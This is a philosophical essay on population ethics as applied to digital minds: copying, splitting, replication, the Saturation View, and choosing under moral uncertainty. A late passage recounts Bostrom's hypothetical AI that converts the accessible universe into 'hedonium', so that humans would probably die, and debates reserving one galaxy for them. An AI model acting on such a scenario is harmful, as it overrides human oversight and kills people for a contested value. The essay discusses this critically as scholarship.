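Many people have the opposite intuition, that a longer life is better than an additional one. Savulescu describes an unpublished survey he ran with Brian Earp and colleagues, in which 198 members of the British public chose between possible future worlds.

| Fewer, longer lives | More, shorter lives | Chose fewer, longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million people, 100 years | 64 million people, 75 years | 69% |
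| 2 million people, 200 years | 64 million people, 100 years | 52% |
| 2 million people, 200 years | 8 million people, 150 years | 36% |

He concludes that people prefer longer lives up to about 150 years and then begin to prefer more people. The choices don't hold welfare equal, since the larger population in the first row has 24 times as many years of life. Most respondents still turned it down, and they may have been thinking about crowding or about which world they would like to live in. If each year of life has a welfare of 1, a critical level between about 97 and 133 would reproduce all three majority choices. But it would also mean that adding a happy 90-year life makes the world worse, which presumably few respondents would accept.

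In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) thinks it is hard to find a fully compelling justification in the existing literature for the common preference to extend a life rather than replace it with a new one. Masny offers a new account of why and when extension is better, and applies it to persons, non-human animals and humanity as a whole.

That range rules out many of the obvious explanations. The explanation can't depend on life plans, because mice have none. It also can't depend on early death, because humanity could end without anyone dying early if people stopped having children. Suppose humanity could last for two million years, or for one million and then give way to an equally happy species for another million. The number and length of lives might be the same in both outcomes, so a critical level would give no reason to prefer either. Comparativism wouldn't help much either,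 because the people of humanity's second million years don't exist in the other outcome and can't be worse off in it. Whatever makes extension better in all three cases must be something that a person, a mouse and a species can each gain by continuing, and that a replacement of equal welfare can't provide.

One possible reason against replacing minds is that each individual has separate value. Some philosophers have used utilitarianism to argue that animals are replaceable, so that a farmer may painlessly kill one if a new animal with at least as much welfare takes its place. *Animal Business* answers with an argument from Chappell about someone who has one dose of anti-venom and two poisoned people to save. A decent person would find the choice horrible, which suggests that each victim matters separately and isn't just a container for welfare. On this view, if an agent ends one mind to make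 room for another, the benefit to the second doesn't cancel the loss to the first. But the second mind's life is a separate good too, so Chappell's point explains why an agent should regret replacement but doesn't by itself explain why it should avoid it.

### Achievement and meaning

One long life might also be better than several short ones because it has room for greater achievements. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, agrees that achievement and meaning are what make a life valuable, but argues that for most people who reach a reasonable age, living longer doesn't add to either.

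He separates what is in someone's interest from what adds value to their life. A healthy 80-year-old has good reasons to want another summer with friends, and he thinks such reasons need not run out at any age. But one beach holiday more or less makes no difference to how good a life was. If Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, it hardly matters that Tillie lived six years longer. Even accomplishments don't simply add up. Rembrandt painted nearly 100 self-portraits, and discovering another wouldn't make him a greater artist.

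Some goals do need time. MacLean had wanted since his youth to see St Petersburg, his grandfather's birthplace, and dying before he got there would have been a real loss. If it had been one of 100 cities on a list and he had expected to see 40 of them, missing it might not have mattered. A life therefore has to be long enough for its central goals, and living longer than that adds little.

MacLean applies this to the division of life between people and sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of life is divided among fewer people. He concludes that countries such as Britain and the United States are not justified in spending healthcare resources on lengthening the normal lifespan. Masny, in *Healthspan extension, completeness of life and justice*, argues on grounds of justice for developing technology that slows or reverses ageing and making it unconditionally available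 to everyone.

An argument for replacement based on MacLean's view has to assume that we can add up the values of different lives, which his own argument doesn't require. On that assumption, if a life reaches its full value at 80 years, two lives of 80 years have twice the value of one life of 160. MacLean's examples also support less than he claims. One holiday may make no difference, but a life with no holidays could well be worse, so things that don't matter individually can matter together. An extra century also differs from an extra holiday because it could include a second career or another family. MacLean limits his practical question to an additional 20 to 50 years.

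Savulescu collects related arguments about what people have invested in their lives. Peter Singer compares life to a Himalayan expedition, which is worse to abandon just below the summit than at the planning stage or on the way home. Ronald Dworkin held that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's because it frustrates more "creative investment". These arguments give the agent a reason not to interrupt minds in the middle of something important, but no reason to prefer one long life. If projects take 40 years, they favour a lifespan of 80 years over one of 100, which would leave the third project half finished. Two minds with 40 years each could complete as many projects as one mind with 80.

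MacLean also gives a reason for wanting some new minds. People value cathedrals, art and the protection of nature partly as a legacy for those who come after them. If everyone lived for ever and nobody new arrived, that part of their value would disappear. Living for ever would also change what it means to choose one project over another, since there would always be time for the rest. An agent might preserve the value of leaving a legacy by creating quite a small number of new minds.

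*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* considers digital doubles that carry on a person's goals, and says that finishing someone's novel after their death could serve their interests. If so, an agent that cares about achievement could sometimes provide it without extending the novelist's life. A double would be less useful when the goal is to experience something oneself.

### Minds that start out mature

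Lewis's argument applies easily to digital minds, but his answer to Logan's sprint doesn't, because copies of an adult mind skip childhood. If yearly welfare is constant and $f$ is the square root, the best lifespan equals the time the start-up resources could have kept a mind running. Each mind should therefore live for 20 years if those resources could run it for 20 years, but for only one second if they could run it for one second. Under the same assumptions, the total view implies that the agent should run as few minds as possible for as long as it can.

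Lewis could reply that nothing very good fits into a second. That is plausible for a mind that has to start from nothing, but a copy could begin with the memory of an entire symphony and hear only the final chord. If welfare consists only of experience, the copy may miss nothing compared with someone who listened from the beginning. But if achievement matters in itself, the copy is worse off, because a mind that starts with the memory of climbing a mountain hasn't climbed it. Achievement may not favour very long lives, but it sets a minimum length that copying can't remove, because the mind has to live long enough to do the thing itself.

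The prioritarian formula also depends on where one life stops and another starts. A thousand one-second copies, each continuing from the last, have far more value when counted as a thousand lives than as a single life of about 17 minutes, even if every experience is the same. Lewis admits that his argument has little force for anyone who denies that a person continues through time, because there is then no lasting individual whose gains can count for less and less. He adds that such people have little reason to want life extension either, since it is unclear why one series of experiences should continue instead of another beginning.

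## What counts as one more mind

Suppose an agent runs a digital mind until it has had a welfare of 50, then stops it. The agent then starts a near-duplicate with the same character and almost all the same memories, which also gets a welfare of 50. The agent has either extended one life or created a second one. Total welfare is 100 either way, so an agent with the total view doesn't need to know which it has done. Neither does an agent that adds up happiness and weighted suffering. The other views give different results in the two cases.

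| View | If this is one life | If these are two lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Average, with no other minds | 100 | 50 |
| Critical-level, with $k = 10$ | 90 | 80 |
| Prioritarian, with the square root | 10 | 14.1 |
| Person-affecting, counting only the first mind | 100 | 50 |

Small changes to the case make it harder to say which column applies. If the agent reloads the exact state an hour later, most people would call it a pause. If it reloads a version from a year earlier, the mind has either lost a year of memories or died and been replaced by its younger self. If it starts the duplicate before stopping the original, two minds exist for a while, which is hard to describe as one life with a gap in it. The agent might also merge the two minds into one that remembers both pasts and gets a further 50. That makes three stretches of 50, and a critical-level agent could subtract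 10 once, twice or three times, for a value of 140, 130 or 120.

A system built like today's language models would raise the question even without any stopping or merging. Operators load one set of trained parameters onto many machines, and each machine handles many conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system is conscious, and that 100 loaded copies hold 10,000 conversations with a welfare of 0.1 each, for a total of 1,000. With $k = 10$, the value is 990 if the model is one mind, 0 if each loaded copy is a mind, and −99,000 if each conversation is. The corresponding prioritarian values are 32, 316 and 3,162, so the two views disagree about which way of counting gives the highest value.

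### King Tut and the critical level

Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that this dependence on identity is a reason to reject critical-level and critical-range views. He imagines a future scientist, Mina, who knows Tutankhamun's DNA, memories and desires. She can create either a duplicate of him or a new person, Bukayo, whose life would be slightly better. Her choice affects nobody else.

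Suppose Tut's life in ancient Egypt had a welfare of 10, the duplicate's life would have 9, and Bukayo's would have 10. On the total view, creating Bukayo is better, by 20 to 19. With a critical level of 4, creating Bukayo has a value of $(10-4)+(10-4)=12$. Creating the duplicate has a value of $(10-4)+(9-4)=11$ if he is a new person, but $(10+9)-4=15$ if he is Tut, whose life has resumed. On a critical-range view with levels from 0 to 4, creating Bukayo is better if the duplicate is a new person, and the two options are incommensurable if the duplicate is Tut.

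Mina may therefore have to find out how closely the duplicate would resemble Tut, perhaps including whether Tut liked honey. Supporters of critical levels had thought their theory had an advantage over the average view because it didn't require research into ancient Egypt.

The agent faces the same problem after it stops its mind at 50. It could start a near-duplicate that would get 45, or an unrelated mind that would get 50. With $k = 10$, the unrelated mind brings the value to 80. The near-duplicate brings it to 85 if it counts as the same mind as the first, and 75 if it doesn't.

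Thornley also describes a machine that replaces a man called Emile, a few cells at a time, with a woman called Leah. At setting 0 it changes nothing, and at setting 1,000 it replaces his whole brain and body. In two of the possible outcomes, Emile stays out of the machine and has a life worth 6 or 8. In a third, he lives a stretch worth 5 and enters the machine, and whoever comes out lives a stretch worth 4. With a critical level of 4, the two lives outside the machine have values of 2 and 4. The third outcome has a value of 5 if one person lives both stretches, which is better than either life outside, but a value of 1 if two people live them, which is worse than either.

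If identity is all or nothing, then at some point replacing a few more cells must turn one person into another. Similarly, an engineer who edited a stopped mind before restarting it could turn it into a different mind by changing one more memory.

The most natural reply is to apply the deduction by degrees. Each setting on the machine could add 0.004 to it, reaching the full 4 at setting 1,000. That removes the sudden drop and suits software that engineers can edit gradually. But Mina still has to study the pharaoh. A defender could accept this and argue that resemblance ought to matter because bringing someone back is better than creating someone new. Thornley finds that hard to believe, particularly if both stretches of life would contain only mild, uniform pleasure.

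Another reply is that a life can't resume once it has stopped. On this view, Mina's duplicate is certainly a new person. However, a life that repeatedly stops for an instant then counts as many short lives, each with its own deduction. Thornley shows that, as a result, for any population of awful lives, some population of wonderful but interrupted lives is worse.

This is a practical problem for digital minds if moving a mind to different hardware counts as ending one life and starting another. Suppose an operator moves a mind 99 times during a life with a welfare of 100. With a deduction of $k = 10$ for each life, the total value is 90 if this is one life and −900 if it is 100 lives. It is hard to see why routine maintenance should give a good life a negative value, so applying the deduction by degrees seems the better reply.

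Thornley has some sympathy for a shorter argument, though he doesn't rely on it. If there is no fact about whether Tut's life has resumed, people can only stipulate an answer, and a stipulation can't make one outcome better than another. This argument seems especially strong for software, where an engineer may know everything about the hardware and the code and still have no answer.

### Copying a mind that is already running

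Philosophers have long discussed fission, a human version of copying in which a surgeon divides someone's brain and puts each half into a replica of their body. Both resulting people remember the original person's life and continue that person's stream of consciousness. Thornley uses such cases to argue against critical-level views and, in a companion paper, against person-affecting views.

Supporters of critical-level views must decide whether to subtract anything when a mind splits. Suppose they do, the critical level is 4, and each new branch gets a welfare of 1 before splitting again. Each split then adds 2 to total welfare but increases the deduction by at least 4. A large enough tree of happy branches is therefore worse than any given population of awful lives, even though every branch continues an earlier one. Thornley concludes that supporters should subtract nothing for a split.

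But then the agent can avoid the critical level by copying existing minds. In the 1,000-unit example with $k = 1$, it added only 35 new minds to the original 100. If copies carry no deduction, it should instead copy the existing minds until there are 368, the same number as on the total view.

A supporter might say that all the branches belong to one life, so a mind with many dull branches has one rich life. As Thornley points out, someone could then meet a stranger who was living the same life as they were. A person with a wonderful life would also be better off splitting into a vast number of barely happy branches.

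The case against person-affecting views concerns a woman called Anna, who could undergo fission, splitting into two successors, Lefty and Righty. If she doesn't split, her welfare is 80. If she does, she gets 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty get 100 each. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, because on that view the happiness of extra people is no reason to create them.

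If Lefty and Righty both count as extra people, Anna gets only 70, so a view that forbids harming existing people for the sake of new ones forbids the split. But the split seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, Anna would have everything that matters in ordinary survival, and it is hard to see how adding Righty could make that worse. Thornley borrows Parfit's question, "How could a double success be a failure?" Counting only one of them as extra would be arbitrary, because the two halves of the brain could be alike in every relevant way.

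A compromise is to give each successor's welfare half weight. Thornley tests it with three options.

| Option | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty | Value with half weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

Anna and Lefty together get 100 in Split B, so Split B seems better for Anna than not splitting, and Righty's existence shouldn't change that. Split C has more welfare than Split B, and it is shared more equally, so Split C also seems better for Anna than not splitting. But with half weights, it comes out worse.

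The remaining answer is that neither successor is an extra mind. A person-affecting agent that adds up welfare must then divide people with wonderful lives into enough barely happy successors to raise the total. In the 1,000-unit example, an agent that cared only about the original 100 minds would give them ten units each if it couldn't copy them. If their copies counted as their own futures, it would run 368 minds in total. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views either give up their concern for what is good for existing people or face versions of the total view's problems.

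Defenders can reply that these versions are less troubling because splitting benefits someone who already exists. Thornley admits he has no further arguments in one case, where people who reproduce by splitting must make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of a vast future. In other cases, he answers that the agent might have to make a happy copy of one person instead of relieving the suffering of another, who gets nothing from the copy.

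Another possible reply is that Anna's concern for her future stays fixed, so she cares half as much about each successor if there are two. Suppose Lefty alone would have a welfare of −100. Adding Righty, with a welfare of −10, would lower Lefty's welfare to −180. The average would rise from −100 to −95, so the change would count as good for Anna, although total suffering would nearly double.

The best reply may be to deny that the welfare of many branches adds up to a great benefit for the original. A mind with a good life could reasonably refuse to become a thousand barely happy ones. Thornley answers that an impersonal view can also decline to add up welfare. That is true, but such a view would no longer be the total view, so the argument supports the total view less strongly than it first appears to.

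### Whether an exact copy adds anything

The arguments about splitting assume that a second stream of happiness is worth having. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. He notes that the answer matters morally, because if copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to doing it.

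On his view, running a mind on two machines in step, so that one can take over if the other fails, doubles the amount of whatever the mind feels. In-between cases are harder to count. According to *Quantity of experience*, the number of identical experiences can be fractional when a system has unreliable parts or is only partly parallel.

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks a separate question: even if there are two experiences, does the second add any value? He imagines that Alice, Bob and others are 21 and dying, but that doctors can scan their brains in time to run them as software. The agent can run Alice's future life $N$ times, either at once or in a row, or run $N$ different people, either at once or in a row. Every life would be equally good. The computers are isolated and each run of Alice gets the same inputs, so her life is identical every time and no copy of her knows about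 the others.

Kent sees no good reason to care whether the lives run together or in sequence. If each life has value $V$, then $N$ runs of Alice are worth $NV$, the same as $N$ different people. Repeating Alice would probably take fewer resources, because it needs only one scan, so an agent that valued the two equally should repeat her. Kent describes two views that reject this equality. On "replication futility", running Alice again adds no value. On "replication inferiority", it adds some value, but less than running someone new.

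Kent thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. The usual explanation of diminishing value, that people get tired of things like oranges, doesn't apply, because no run of Alice remembers the others. He would be glad of an extra year of life, but would feel little extra gratitude if told that the same year would also run elsewhere. He suggests that fairness may explain part of the intuition, since Alice gets every life and the other people get none.

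Kent's case is narrower than the agent's, because a near-duplicate that continues from where the first mind stopped will have new experiences, so its life isn't a repeat. Replication matters most when the agent resets a mind. In the earlier example of declining welfare, an agent with the total view started a fresh version every 31 hours when copying took very few resources. If every version replayed the same 31 hours, the whole series would be worth no more than a single run under replication futility.

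Replication futility is much less attractive when the repeated life is bad. If repeating happiness adds nothing because the experience already exists, repeating torture should add nothing either, and very few people would accept that. Replication inferiority has a milder version of the same problem.

Small differences between copies are also a problem. Suppose one run of Alice contains a glitch that briefly changes the shade of a single pixel in her vision. Kent argues that this can't turn a worthless repeat into a life of full value. An AI told only that identical lives don't count separately could fill the universe with trivial variations on one life. It would need a measure of how different two lives are, and a rule for how value depends on that difference.

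Kent worries that such a measure might rank some groups of humans as less valuable because their members are too alike. He suggests treating any two present-day humans as infinitely different for all practical purposes. He is less sure about ants, cows or future digital minds.

### The monoculture problem

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory that the philosopher William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, tries to supply such a rule. It starts from the "monoculture problem", which is that under most population axiologies, the best use of fixed resources is to find the mind that produces the most value per unit of resources and copy it as often as possible.

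Two common principles imply that copies of one mind can be better than the same number of different minds. Pareto holds that if the same minds exist in two worlds, and some are better off in one while none is worse off, that world is better. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of minds at each welfare level. Suppose three very different minds have welfare of 8, 9 and 10. Pareto implies that raising them all to 10 would be better. Anonymity implies that this would be as good as having three copies of the best-off mind, each at 10. The three copies are therefore better than the three different minds at their original levels.

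Forethought's main argument against this conclusion is that few people would choose to relive their single best moment for ever, even if they could never get bored. If variety matters within one life, it may matter across lives too.

A reader commenting on the short version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* objects that copies of one person would have either imaginary relationships or a very dull society. If so, they would be worse off, and the total view could explain why variety is better. This seems right for many actual choices. But an agent could copy a whole community, and the same question would arise on a larger scale, though copying an entire, richly varied society is less obviously a loss.

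### How many similar minds the Saturation View allows

The Saturation View arranges possible types of experience on a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own region in proportion to its welfare. The value of a region rises with intensity, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. In simplified form, the value of a world is

$$V = \int \varphi(I^+(t))\,d\mu(t) - \int \varphi(I^-(t))\,d\mu(t),$$

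where $I^+(t)$ and $I^-(t)$ are the intensities of good and bad experience around type $t$, $\varphi$ is the function with the ceiling, and $\mu$ measures the size of each region.

Forethought illustrates this with a grid of nine cells and $\varphi(x)=x/(x+1)$, so no cell can be worth more than 1. A happy mind spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the neighbouring ones. If 600 units of welfare all come from one type in the middle of an edge, six cells get 100 each and the value is 5.94. The value stays below 6 however many copies the agent makes of that one type. If the 600 units come equally from all eight types around the edge, the value is 8.85.

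In the 1,000-unit example, the view changes which minds the agent should create more than it changes how many. With only one type available, more total welfare is always better, so the best number is still 368. Now suppose there are four equally efficient types that don't overlap, and a region with total welfare $W$ has value $100W/(100+W)$. Running 368 copies of one type gives a value of 79, while running 92 of each type gives 192. Once there are 368 copies of one type, another unit of welfare from that type adds less than a twentieth as much value as the first unit from a new type. The agent should therefore accept much less efficient designs to get more variety.

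Forethought has a much higher ceiling in mind than 100. It proposes that value should rise almost in proportion to welfare until there are vast numbers of near-duplicates. In its example, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling. With a ceiling that high, an agent with 1,000 units would behave almost exactly as it would on the total view.

In *The Saturation View*, a reply to readers' comments, MacAskill contrasts the Saturation View with the idea that identical experiences are a single experience. If they are, an exact copy of an experience adds no value, but a copy with one background colour changed adds full value. On the Saturation View, either copy adds almost as much value as the original, and further copies of either kind add less and less as their number grows.

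This gives the agent a way to deal with the mind it stopped and the near-duplicate it started. By default, the view counts experiences instead of lives, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the two are the same mind. It only needs to know how similar their experiences are, which is a matter of degree. But someone has to draw the landscape of experiences. *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critique from the Cosmos Institute, rejects the picture of experience as a fixed map that can be measured and scored.

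### The ceiling and other objections

Another reader of Forethought's summary asks why value should have a ceiling. If total value grew logarithmically with the number of copies, each further copy would still add less than the one before, but the total would never stop rising. Enough barely happy lives would then outweigh any utopia, and the repugnant conclusion would return.

Forethought's draft gives two reasons for the ceiling. First, some rich and varied world seems at least as good as any number of copies of one mind, even an extremely happy one. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee this. Second, there is only so much landscape to fill. Someone who thinks another happy mind always adds a fixed amount of value will reject both reasons, so the ceiling rests on the same intuition as the rest of the theory.

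For an agent with limited resources, the choice may make little difference. Suppose a region with total welfare $W$ has value $\log_{10}(1+W)$. A world with 100 separate types, each with a total welfare of 999, has a value of 300. To match it, a single type would need a total welfare of about $10^{300}$, more than any physically possible agent could produce.

The ceiling isn't enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because barely good experiences might be varied enough to fill the whole landscape. Forethought therefore assumes that such experiences can fill only a small part of it. It argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be barely good, and that the landscape should be drawn to fit our moral judgements. The second argument builds the desired answer into the theory. If the theory counts experiences, lives that mix great joy with great suffering also remain a problem,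 because they can be varied and still barely worth living overall.

Thornley objects that moving from copies to varied minds makes someone's life worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that the same is true of any theory that values art or nature for its own sake, and that a person who chooses a varied life also gives up some of their best moments. The second reply is weaker, because that person later enjoys the variety, but a mind gets nothing from the variety of other minds. Thornley's objection is also weaker when the agent hasn't created anyone yet, since the copies and the varied minds could be entirely different individuals.

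The view also makes the value of a new mind depend on minds elsewhere. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, criticise another theory for letting lives that seem irrelevant affect the value of adding a new one. Forethought replies that only similar minds affect a new mind's value, so ancient Egyptians will rarely matter to a choice today. Digital minds are the exception, because an agent deciding whether to run a popular design would need to know how many copies other operators had already run.

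Forethought considers suffering the most serious problem. If bad experiences have a ceiling too, further suffering counts for almost nothing once a region is nearly full. With $\varphi(x)=x/(x+1)$, a region with 999 units of suffering has a value of −0.999. Adding a million units lowers it by less than 0.001, while adding 0.01 units of happiness in an empty region raises the total by 0.0099. The agent should therefore accept the extra million units of suffering to create one faint pleasure of a new kind. Without a ceiling on suffering, the agent would have to give up an almost certain utopia to avoid a minuscule chance of enough suffering. Forethought prefers an astronomically distant ceiling, which makes the first problem rare but doesn't remove it.

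## How an agent unsure between the views would choose

The Saturation View's trouble with suffering adds one more theory to a long list with at least one result that is hard to accept. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no amount of further theorising will produce a ranking of populations that meets all five of these conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
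- General Non-Extreme Priority. Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones matters at least as much as a slight gain for one other person.
- Non-Elitism. It is acceptable to lower the best-off person slightly if this brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism. There is some number of lives, at some level of misery, that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
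- Weak Quality Addition. Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of horrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The total view violates the last condition. Replacing ten billion people at 100 with a billion people at −1,000 and slightly more than 200 trillion people at 0.01 raises the total. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and someone who accepts the ordinary repugnant conclusion may still reject this one. The prioritarian formula has the same problem. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, since both can imply that adding lives of torment is better than adding enough mildly happy ones.

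A critical range doesn't help. The theorem allows a theory to leave some populations unranked, but a theory still violates Weak Non-Sadism if it treats adding the happy people as incomparable with adding the miserable ones.

Knutsson, who defends a suffering-focused view, says that the theorems are no problem for views like his. Most of them assume that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering, which he thinks a good theory should deny. In this theorem, that assumption is part of General Non-Extreme Priority, so the proof doesn't apply to views that reject that condition. But the strictest suffering-focused view also violates Egalitarian Dominance, because it implies that a world of bliss is no better than an equally large world of faint contentment if neither contains any suffering.

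### Whether an AI should have one fixed objective

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley concludes from results like this that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single, certain objective. It could leave some outcomes unranked or spread its confidence over several complete rankings.

In the mere addition paradox, three judgements seemed right: A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. Any complete ranking must reject at least one of them. So if the agent divides its confidence among such rankings, its probabilities that each judgement is wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a probability of 1/3 or more of being wrong. For a circle of $n$ judgements, that minimum is $1/n$.

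This seems right as an account of what the agent should believe. It may not improve what the agent does, though, because the agent still has to choose how many minds to create. If it averages its rankings, Arrhenius's theorem applies to the resulting single ranking too. If it leaves A and B unranked, it needs some other way to choose between them. The practical benefit probably lies in what the agent does before choosing, such as asking people or preferring options it can undo. Eckersley also offers two unproven conjectures connecting uncertainty about objectives with the risk of severe unintended consequences.

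### The choice between 100 and 368 minds

In the 1,000-unit example, suppose the agent must either keep the original 100 minds or expand to 368. It has some confidence in each of three views. The person-affecting view here counts only the original minds.

| View | Credence | Value of 100 minds | Value of 368 minds | Effect of expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40% | 230.3 | 367.9 | +137.6 |
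| Person-affecting | 35% | 230.3 | 100.0 | −130.3 |
| Average | 25% | 2.30 | 1.00 | −1.30 |

The agent could follow the view in which it has the highest credence, and would then expand. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, give several objections to this approach, two of which apply here. First, the agent expands although it is 60% confident that expanding makes things worse. Second, its choice depends on how someone counts theories. Suppose we split the total view's 40% equally between two versions that disagree about which lives are neutral. Each version then has 20%, so the person-affecting view has the highest credence and the agent stays at 100, even though its moral beliefs haven't changed.

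Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected value. The agent multiplies each view's gain or loss by its credence and adds up the results:

$$0.40 \times 137.6 - 0.35 \times 130.3 - 0.25 \times 1.30 \approx 9.1.$$

The sum is positive, so the agent should expand if one point of average welfare is worth the same as one point of total welfare. Neither view implies that they are worth the same. If a point of average welfare is worth more than about 29 points of total welfare, the sum becomes negative and the agent should stay at 100.

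An agent can naturally put the total and person-affecting views on the same scale by giving a unit of welfare for an existing mind the same value on both. The two views agree about how good it is to benefit an existing mind and disagree only about whether other minds count too. This method doesn't settle the scale for the average view, because the multiplier depends on how many minds exist. If ten minds exist, raising each one's welfare by one point adds 10 to the total and 1 to the average, which suggests multiplying the average by 10. If 100 minds exist, it suggests multiplying by 100. The agent would create more minds with the first multiplier but not with the second.

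*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses variance voting, which rescales each theory so that the values it assigns to the options are equally spread out. When there are only two options, the gap between them becomes the same size on every view, and the choice becomes a vote weighted by credence. The agent then stays at 100, by 60% to 40%. Rescaling stops a theory from winning merely because it uses big numbers, but it also gives a view on which the choice hardly matters as much influence as one on which it matters enormously.

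### Why large numbers favour the total view

Suppose the agent has a million units instead of 1,000, and there are still only 100 existing minds. If those minds share all the units, their combined welfare is 921. The best policy on the total view is now to have about 367,900 minds, each with a welfare of 1. Expanding therefore adds about 367,000 to the total, but the original minds lose 821 between them.

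| Resources | Total view's gain from expanding | Original minds' loss | Credence in the total view needed to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 138 | 130 | 49% |
| 1 million units | 367,000 | 821 | 0.2% |

The last column applies when the agent puts the rest of its credence in the person-affecting view, or in the average view with a multiplier of 100. In the second row, an agent that is 99% confident that expansion is a mistake should expand anyway. The gain grows with the number of minds the resources can support, while the original minds' loss grows only with the logarithm of what they might have had.

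Greaves and Ord find that, however small the agent's credence in the total view, the agent will choose as that view recommends when the numbers are large enough. They show this for three kinds of choice: adding one person, taking risks with human extinction to benefit people alive now, and making sacrifices to settle other planets. They accept that some readers will take this as an argument against maximising expected value, and have some sympathy with that reaction. I share it, because an agent that follows a theory it thinks is almost certainly false, on the grounds that the stakes are larger under that theory, doesn't seem to take its other beliefs seriously.

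The result also depends on the scale chosen for the average view. Setting that view's multiplier by a population of 367,900 instead of 100 raises its loss to about three million, which outweighs the total view's gain when the agent gives both views equal credence.

Value can also grow with the number of minds under other views. Suppose the agent has a credence of 10% in the total view and 30% in a critical-level view with $k = 1$. When the numbers are large enough for these two views to determine the choice, the agent should act as if the critical level were 0.75, the average of 0 and 1 weighted by credence. Each mind then gets 5.75 units instead of 2.72, and a million units support about 174,000 minds instead of 368,000. The background populations that Tarsney and Thomas describe would have a similar effect, since they make the average view behave like a critical-level view.

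Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness, are unbounded too. Suppose each new mind has 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering, for a net welfare of 1. On a view that multiplies suffering by 50, the mind has a value of −3.9. If the agent's credence in that view is more than about a quarter of its credence in the total view, each such mind it adds lowers expected value. When many minds could be created, expected value therefore depends mostly on the views that count every new mind, and some of those views oppose creation.

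### Deals between the views

The agent could instead choose as if a representative of each view were bargaining with the others, caring only about how that view ranks the options. This can lead to options that a choice between 100 and 368 minds excludes. For example, the agent might give the original minds 525 of the 1,000 units, or 5.25 each, and use the other 475 to run about 175 new minds, each with a welfare of 1.

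| Option | Original minds' welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between 100 and 368 minds | 165.1 | 299.1 | 1.65 |
| The deal | 165.8 | 340.6 | 1.24 |

The total and person-affecting views both favour this deal over a coin toss. The average view doesn't, so a representative of that view would want something in return. Each side's bargaining power also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the agent would then leave the 100 minds alone, the representative of the person-affecting view has no reason to give up anything.

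Deals become much more attractive when resources are vast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that maximises pleasure by converting the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. He suggests reserving one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans, other animals and their descendants. About a hundred billion galaxies would remain for hedonium, so the outcome would be nearly as good in fractional terms. Bostrom says he would be inclined to choose this, and that the choice is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

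Olle Häggström disputes the last claim in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). The two plans differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so he thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant. The reserve might hold $10^{24}$ thriving beings instead of a possible $10^{45}$ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that is an enormous loss, and he compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but denies that choosing it takes hedonistic utilitarianism seriously.

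He is right about the total view, on which the badness of a loss depends on its size and not on its fraction of the whole. Maximising expected value doesn't justify the reserve either, because if every being counts equally, the $10^{45}$ outweigh the $10^{24}$ unless the agent's credence in the total view is below about one in $10^{21}$. The reserve makes better sense as a bargain, in which advocates of the total view give up one galaxy in a hundred billion so that advocates of rival views will accept their claim to the others.

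Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar division, with 99.99% of resources going to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. From a total utilitarian perspective, they say, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the economy much larger.

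*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post written for Arb Research, replies that the 90% figure needs an argument, because a rich economy doesn't guarantee it. Its guess is that the argument relies on each extra unit of resources adding less welfare than the last. Even diminishing returns may not be enough. In the logarithmic example, cutting a person's share to a ten-thousandth reduces their welfare by 9.2. This is a 10% loss only if their welfare would otherwise have been 92, which takes about $10^{40}$ units per person. If welfare instead levels off, so that a share of $c$ gives a welfare of $1 - 1/c$, someone who gets a hundred units instead of a million keeps 99% of their welfare. The deal is therefore very good for humans if there is a limit to how well a human life can go, but it may be quite poor if there isn't.

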